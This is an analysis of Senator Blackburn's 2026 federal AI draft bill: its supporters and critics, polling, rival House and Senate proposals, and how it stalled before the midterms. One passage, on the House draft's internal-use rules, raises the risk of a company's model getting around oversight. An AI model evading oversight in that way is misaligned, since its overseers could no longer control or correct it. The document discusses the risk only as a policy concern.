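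In June, the center's Maldonado (2026) welcomed another large federal AI bill, the rival House draft, in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*. She called it "one of the most serious federal attempts yet" at a coherent national framework, and liked its transparency rules for the most powerful systems, its independent audits and its single federal standard. The center seems to disagree with Blackburn mainly about which duties Congress should impose, and whether companies would get relief from state laws in return.

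Free-market groups focused on how the bill differs from Trump's policies despite its name. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* called the draft the "foremost opponent" of the president's AI policy, and compared calling the bill Trumpian to classifying a whale shark as a whale. The Foundation for American Innovation called it "maximalist," in contrast to the "minimally burdensome" national standard the administration wanted. The Consumer Choice Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong* had argued much the same about the December outline.

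The free-speech critics also came largely from the right. The Cato Institute called the proposal a "kitchen sink" of rules for AI and the internet that might do more harm than good, according to AlterNet's *'Make users numb': Trump bill slammed as dangerous by right-wing think tank*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI plan clears the field* objected to the neutrality rules for AI that federal agencies buy. It warned that a future progressive administration would "gleefully exploit" the government's power to decide what counts as unbiased. Conservatives who like Title XVI should take that warning seriously, because future officials will enforce the same text.

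Supporters answer the complaint that repealing Section 230 is reckless by pointing to the two-year delay. Cochrane and his colleague Michael Toscano, who wrote the Institute for Family Studies essay, see the delay as a way of "forcing industry to the table." In their view, Title III sets a deadline for negotiating a better law, and companies that now block every change would have to bargain. But Congress could miss the deadline, as it often does, and the repeal would then take effect with nothing in its place.

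### Who is missing from the list

No AI developer is among the named supporters, though some technology companies had endorsed parts of the draft when they were separate bills. OpenAI and YouTube backed the NO FAKES Act, which is now Title XII, and Microsoft and Apple backed the Kids Online Safety Act, now Title IV. The added titles seem to have lost the draft these companies' support, since a company that could accept a rule on voice clones had little reason to endorse a package that would also expose it to new lawsuits.

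The industry mainly asked Congress for relief from state laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favor of federal rather than state regulation. The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. According to CNBC, Leading the Future wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" but denies that it opposes all state laws. Blackburn's draft offered developers very little, because it would impose heavy new federal duties on them and still require them to follow most state laws.

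The announced supporters also include no civil-liberties groups. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation do not appear to have issued statements on the March draft as a whole. But both have opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, which the draft includes, over its effects on lawful speech, so neither seems likely to endorse the bill.

Blackburn lists communities among the four groups her bill protects, but no consumer or ratepayer organization endorsed its electricity provisions. No union endorsed its reports on AI layoffs, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, is not on the list of supporters even though it supports the NO FAKES Act. The bill's name may be part of the reason. An acronym that spells "Trump" could help with Republican senators, but it makes the bill awkward for organizations whose members or allies are mostly Democrats.

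### Blackburn's own case

In her 27 April column, Blackburn argued that companies in almost every industry have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm from their products, so people can board a plane, buy a coffee pot or fill a prescription knowing they are protected. "The one exception," she wrote, is "Big Tech," and children have suffered the most as a result. She had just joined bereaved parents at a rally outside the Capitol.

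This argument makes the package more unified than Omaar acknowledged. Many of the titles would make companies pay costs that now fall on others, such as a child's medical treatment, a songwriter's lost income or a neighborhood's higher electricity bill. The principle does not explain the political bias audits or the shared research computers, but it connects most of what the child-safety and creator groups wanted.

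Blackburn exaggerated the exception, however. The verdicts she cited in California and New Mexico show that technology companies have some duties to their users. It would have been more accurate to say that Section 230 gives online services a protection that airlines and coffee-pot makers lack.

She also wrote that every American has a constitutional right to benefit from creative work, citing Article I, Section 8. That section lets Congress grant copyrights and patents but does not itself create a right. Congress has always set limits on the rights it grants, including fair use.

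She claimed that AI threatens to cut musicians' incomes by a quarter in the coming years. She gave no source, but the figure resembles a 2024 forecast for CISAC, an international federation of royalty-collecting societies, which put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC has a stake in the result, and the forecast depended on assumptions about how many people would choose AI music, so it is better evidence of the industry's fears than of musicians' future incomes.

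Blackburn promised companies "the regulatory certainty they need to invest and innovate." Titles I and VII might provide some of that certainty by establishing that chatbots are products and that their developers owe a duty of care. But the draft leaves the details of that duty to later FTC rules and keeps most state laws. Parts of the column also describe the December outline rather than the March text.

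### What the polls measured

Blackburn and her supporters also cited public opinion. Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) announced what it called "the broadest national polling to date" and described siding with technology companies over families as politically toxic. The supporters' most frequently used figures come from several surveys.

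| Where the figure appeared | Pollster and sample | What people were asked, as supporters describe it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Its own polling of voters, no sample size given | Whether Congress should preempt state AI laws | Opposed, 3 to 1 |
| Institute for Family Studies | Its own polling of voters, no sample size given | Whether to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of the AI industry's growth | Children first, 9 to 1 |
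| Institute for Family Studies | Its own survey of 6,200 voters, with extra respondents in five Republican states | Whether Trump voters in those states would switch to candidates who favor AI safeguards for children | Willing to switch, no percentage given |
| The Daily Signal | OnMessage Strategies, voters, 5–9 March 2026 | Whether they prefer a candidate who protects minors or one who wants no AI restrictions | 77% chose protecting minors |
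| Blackburn | No pollster named | Whether technology companies should be accountable for their role in social media addiction | 86% yes |
| Axios, quoting the Alliance for a Better Future's launch video | No pollster named | Whether they worry about where AI is headed | 83% yes |

A simple random sample of 6,200 people has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so sample size is not the main problem. Interviewing extra people in Republican states is also normal. It lets a pollster study those states closely and then weight them properly in any national total.

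The wording of the questions matters much more. Few people will put an industry's growth ahead of children's safety, and very few politicians campaign for no restrictions on AI, so a senator learns little about how to vote from a large majority on either question. Promises to switch parties over one issue also don't predict elections well, because voters in a real race care about prices, immigration and other issues too.

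None of these questions was about the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act or what it would require. Pollsters could more usefully ask whether adults would show identification to use a chatbot, whether a 16-year-old should be able to use an AI companion with a parent's permission, or whether a researcher should need a license to train a small model on old novels. Support would probably be lower, since each question includes a drawback. Blackburn's 86% figure is even less relevant to the draft's AI provisions because it concerns social media.

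The Institute for Family Studies reported that voters oppose overriding state AI laws by three to one, in an essay that also quotes Blackburn's call for "one federal rulebook." If that result is accurate, the draft's text, which leaves most of those laws in place, is closer to public opinion than the slogan she used to promote it.

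## Rival bills and the fate of the draft, May to December 2026

As of early December 2026, Blackburn does not appear to have introduced the March draft as a bill, so it has no number or formal cosponsors, and no committee has had a bill to hear or vote on. Some news reports were unclear about the draft's status. The Daily Signal wrote in April that she had "introduced" the Act on 18 March, but on that day her office called the text a discussion draft.

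In the Daily Signal interview, Blackburn described her draft as "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee." By June she was negotiating a much smaller package, which she does not appear to have introduced either. Some of the bills inside the draft advanced further on their own. The Kids Online Safety Act, the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act all cleared Senate committees. The Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), published by Blackburn's office.

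### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The first big rival to Blackburn's draft came from the House. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At 269 pages, it was almost as long as Blackburn's text. It too was a discussion draft, and Obernolte wanted comments from experts and the public before formally introducing it.

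The House draft concentrates on the most powerful models and on AI's effects on workers. Its main safety duties would apply to frontier developers that took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each would have to publish a framework explaining whether its models could pose a "catastrophic risk," which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also cover how the company protects its unpublished model weights, responds to serious safety incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

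On these subjects the House draft is closer to Blackburn's December outline than to her March text, which dropped both the public reports on frontier models and the preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk.

The rule on internal use would fill a gap in Title VI, whose ban on release would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in a month later. The House draft would have required OpenAI to publish a plan for managing the risk that a model used inside the company might get around oversight. The plan might not have prevented the attack, but auditors could have checked the tests against it.

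Title VI sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, while the House draft makes that amount the maximum. The House version would be fairer to a company that made an honest mistake, and its revenue threshold would spare most universities and startups. But the largest developers could easily afford $1 million a day.

### Which state laws the House draft would override

For three years, the House draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, reported by Roll Call, California could no longer enforce, for example, its law requiring developers to post summaries of their training data, or part of another law on watermarking AI content. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but the draft does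 not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

The line between development and use is clear in some cases. A state that requires employers to tell job applicants that software ranked them is regulating use, while one that requires a developer to describe its training data is regulating development. A law requiring chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line is harder to classify. A company might have to retrain its model to comply, so it could argue that the state was regulating development. The state would reply that it was regulating only what the chatbot does once people are using it. Groups concerned with AI safety warned that the preemption would reach further in practice than its wording suggests, and disputes like this one are a good reason to take the warning seriously.

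Two of Blackburn's April supporters opposed the House draft's preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Days before the draft's release, his group had started running advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her not to block state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control, but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Tech Times reported that labor unions, consumer advocates and other House Democrats also objected. Support came mainly from those who wanted a single national standard, including the Center for Data Innovation, which had dismissed Blackburn's text as a mood board.

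Carson and Steinhauser's reaction helps explain why they had praised Blackburn. The House draft offered stronger public oversight of frontier developers, the subject closest to Steinhauser's work, than Title VI of Blackburn's March draft. Both men still opposed the House draft because of what states would lose, whereas Blackburn's would have overridden very little state law.

### Liability, children and copyright

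The two drafts overlap less than their length suggests. Blackburn's draft would give injured people a new right to sue AI developers, while the House draft would enforce its safety rules with fines. The House draft would probably still allow ordinary negligence suits, because negligence law does not specifically regulate AI development. Emma's parents could therefore still sue under state law, but they would not have the federal claim in Title VII of Blackburn's draft.

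Protecting children is a main part of Blackburn's draft but a minor part of the House one. Steinhauser complained that existing state laws do far more for child safety than the House proposal would. Obernolte and Trahan could answer that other House members were already writing a separate children's package, which passed later that month.

The two drafts would have opposite effects on what copyright holders can learn about training data. Title XIII would help Rosa, the invented country singer, find out whether a developer had trained a model on her memoir. The House draft would suspend California's disclosure law, which is weaker than Title XIII because it requires only general summaries of training data. A company in favor of preemption would reply that training-data rules should be uniform, since nobody trains a separate model for each state. That is true, but a uniform rule could require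 disclosure everywhere.

### Blackburn's smaller package

Blackburn was meanwhile seeking a deal with the White House. Her spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 June, that she was "spearheading" talks to finish the text of an AI preemption package. The package would override some state AI laws and include the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification.

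The override would last three years, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The package would also establish the federal AI standards center in law and require certain developers to address risks before releasing their models. The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026) also lists the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check users' ages. Some conservative groups wanted more, including the SCREEN Act's age checks for pornography sites.

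The reported contents did not include the repeal of Section 230, the right to sue over defective AI products, or the rule that unauthorized training is not fair use. Several groups that had praised the March draft would have lost the provisions they liked most. Songwriters would still have gained control over imitations of their voices, but not over the use of their songs to train models.

Blackburn also compromised on state law. Her spokesperson denied that the package was "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" and described it as "subject-matter" preemption. Under this approach, Congress takes over certain subjects and leaves the others to the states, so federal law can override a state law even when a company could obey both. Most of the March draft overrides a state law only where it conflicts with the federal one.

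The package's effect on state laws depended more on which subjects it listed as federal than on its label, and the negotiators had not yet published a text. If the list included the testing of frontier models, California could lose its law on catastrophe protocols, which would survive the March draft almost intact. A list covering only digital replicas would leave that law in place.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, warned that the bills together "would fundamentally change the internet as we know it." It feared that the FTC would gain power over lawful speech and that age checks would end anonymous browsing. Blackburn also faced objections from child-safety groups, which were reluctant to give up state laws that the package would override.

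### Cruz and the summer talks

Any such package would probably have needed the help of Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. On 21 July he said that if Blackburn introduced her bill, he would "expect to support it" and intended to hold a markup, a session where a committee amends and votes on a bill. NAMIC (2026), a trade association for mutual insurance companies, called this a pivot from his earlier position. It also warned that other committee business could delay the markup until September, and that the House and Senate would struggle to agree on the children's provisions before the end of the year.

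Cruz's public offer committed him to little, because his committee had no bill to consider. But in an Oval Office meeting that summer, he told Trump that the wider package had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relied on reporting by Politico. Cruz may have thought the bill worth a committee vote and still doubted that it could get 60 votes in the full Senate.

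Blackburn was still optimistic after an Oval Office meeting of her own, possibly the same one, and said publicly that she hoped to get the agreement "across the finish line" before the end of the year. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described both Trump and Cruz as reluctant. It attributed this partly to the House having already advanced its own children's package.

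On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act as a standalone bill. This advanced Blackburn's best-known bill but set back her package, which depended on senators accepting preemption in order to protect children. They had less reason to accept it once the children's bill was moving separately.

### The September talks on catastrophic risk

In September, three senators, not including Blackburn, were discussing a bill about the most dangerous AI models. They were Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the talks, which was based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them.

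The bill would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Cruz singled out biological and nuclear threats. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

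No text from the Senate talks was public when Stan wrote, so nobody outside them could tell whether any clause came from Blackburn's draft. The shared phrase "duty of care" is weak evidence of borrowing, because the two duties address different harms. Title I of Blackburn's draft would protect chatbot users such as Emma from ordinary foreseeable harm, including an eating disorder. The Senate negotiators were concerned with disasters, and their duty would not protect her.

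Their plan also went further than Title VI, which would make developers submit models for testing but would still let them release models that did badly. After the events of July, a power to block releases was easier to defend than when Blackburn published her draft.

The senators disagreed mainly about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Her condition was reasonable, because a company knows its own model best but has billions of dollars at stake in the result. Trump favored a lighter approach, and in September he reached an agreement with AI companies on reviewing their own technology. But only a federal law could have given those companies dependable relief from state rules, so they still had a reason to want the Senate talks to succeed.

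The main proposals of 2026 differed as follows:

| Proposal | State AI laws | Most powerful models | Children | Creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's March draft | Leaves most in force | Compulsory federal tests, with no power to block a release over the results | Duty of care, age checks, ban on AI companions | No fair use for unauthorized training, control over digital replicas |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Published risk frameworks, audits twice a year | Not a main subject | Overrides California's law on training-data summaries |
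| Blackburn's package, June | Overrides laws on certain subjects for three years | Certain developers must address risks before release | Kids Online Safety Act, age verification | NO FAKES Act |
| Senate talks, September | Overrides state laws | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, power to block releases | None reported | None reported |

Blackburn had used the phrase "one federal rulebook," but three of the four rival proposals would displace more state law than her March draft.

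### Cruz blocks the NO FAKES Act

On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass at least one piece of her agenda, the NO FAKES Act. She asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a formal vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee that summer, but he objected on the floor, Raw Story reported.

Cruz said the bill wasn't ready. He was concerned about free speech, including whether it might cover satire or the AI-generated images that Trump often shares. Blackburn replied that it targeted scams that would clearly be illegal offline. The version in her March draft exempts satire and parody, which weakens the concern that the law would prohibit them, but cautious websites might still remove them.

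Chris Coons, the bill's Democratic sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is." The bill had been through hearings, technical review and a committee vote. Cruz, who had blocked a different AI safety bill the day before, noted that the only major AI-related bill to become law in this Congress was his own. That law makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

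Thune could still have scheduled a debate and an ordinary vote after the objection, but that would have taken days of Senate time, and senators were about to leave to campaign. The episode was discouraging for the larger draft because the NO FAKES Act had drawn an objection even though it had unanimous committee support and dealt with only one subject. A 17-title bill would have given every senator many more reasons to object.

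### Why Congress did not act before the midterms

As the Senate began its last week before the elections, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that only the data center electricity bill had a plausible chance of passing. That bill failed on the same day as Blackburn's request.

Republicans held the White House and both chambers, and their hardest arguments were with one another, so partisanship does not explain most of this. House Republicans would not accept the Senate's duty of care for social media companies. Cruz and Blackburn had distrusted each other's plans since their deal on the state-law moratorium collapsed in 2025. In June, Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP lawmakers push for new national AI legislation* reported that the White House, House leaders and Blackburn were each developing legislation while trying to agree on a framework. They never settled on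 one text.

Linking preemption to the children's bills made agreement harder. Supporters of preemption needed those bills to attract votes, but preemption drove away some of the people who cared most about children. If either side believed it could get what it wanted separately, it had no reason to compromise. By August the children's groups had good reason to believe this, since their bills were passing committees without preemption.

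The defense bill offered another route, because Congress passes one every year and legislators often attach unrelated measures to it. In June Chuck Grassley and Richard Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, filed two technology bills as amendments to it, Axios reported. The DEFIANCE Act addresses sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent, and the STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. Each amendment would have to be chosen for debate and then win a vote to become part of the Senate's bill. Neither comes from the 17 titles of Blackburn's draft, so passing them would not enact any of it.

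### A Democratic Congress in January

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the 3 November elections (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). They gained four Senate seats, giving them a majority of at least 51 to 49 (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*, 2026).

Republicans keep control until the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, even if one chamber has passed it. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number and has to go through committee again. The House would have to vote again on its children's package, and the Senate committees would have to vote again on the Kids Online Safety Act, the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act.

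The March draft cannot lapse because it was never a bill, and any senator can still introduce its text. But the committee work on the separate bills inside it would be lost, and that work is the only formal progress any of its titles have made.

The new majority changes which titles are likely to advance. Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chairmanship, and Maria Cantwell is in line to succeed him. She sponsored the bill that Title XIV, on labels for AI-generated content, is based on, and she joined Blackburn in defeating the 2025 moratorium. Democrats have much less reason to advance the political bias audits or the rule against "woke AI."

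But Democrats cannot pass an AI law alone. With 51 Senate seats, they would need nine Republicans to end a filibuster. Trump could also veto whatever passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The need for support from both parties favors bills that already have many sponsors on each side, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. It also means preemption could return. Three House Democrats had backed a three-year version in June, although many of their colleagues disliked it.

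Several of the senators who negotiated these bills are leaving. Klobuchar won the race for governor of Minnesota, and Durbin, the lead sponsor of the product liability bill that became Title VII, is retiring. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who between them led the bills behind Titles IV, V and VI, will remain.

### Blackburn becomes governor

Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee while promoting her draft. In the August primary she won 43.4% of the vote, against 32.9% for John Rose and 23.4% for Monty Fritts. In November she beat the Democrat Jerri Green by 45.5% to 43%, with 9.3% going to an independent (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). *Tennessee elects first female governor* (Davis, 2026) calls this the closest margin in 130 years.

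John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Skinner that Tennessee had shifted 10 to 12 points toward the Democrats. A statewide swing that large makes the close result poor evidence of what voters thought about Blackburn's AI proposals.

Blackburn will probably resign from the Senate only moments before her inauguration as governor on 16 January, according to Motycka in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*. Tennessee's governor fills a vacant Senate seat, so if she resigned much earlier, the current governor, Bill Lee, could choose her successor. Rau (2026), in *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate*, reported that she wants to make the choice herself. The appointee will serve until voters fill the seat in the November 2028 election.

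The possible successors being mentioned include Representative Tim Burchett, the former prison-company executive Damon Hininger and Glenn Jacobs, a former county mayor. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was also a possibility, but Blackburn had reportedly stopped considering him by early November. Geer expects her to pick a loyal ally with similar views. That person might well reintroduce her AI proposals, but would be a new senator in the minority party, without her committee experience or her years of work with Blumenthal and Coons.

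Blackburn will also have about 13 days as a senator in the new Congress. She could use them to introduce the March draft, which would give it a bill number. But she would not be there to negotiate over it, so someone else would need to take it up.

She will have more direct power over AI law in Nashville than in Washington. IAPP noted before the election that as governor she could turn her views into the kind of state bills she was trying to limit in Congress. Tennessee could require its own age checks for chatbots or ban AI companions for minors, and Republicans hold enough seats in the legislature to do either without Democratic votes. The state could not repeal Section 230, change the federal rules on fair use or require the Energy Department to test a model.
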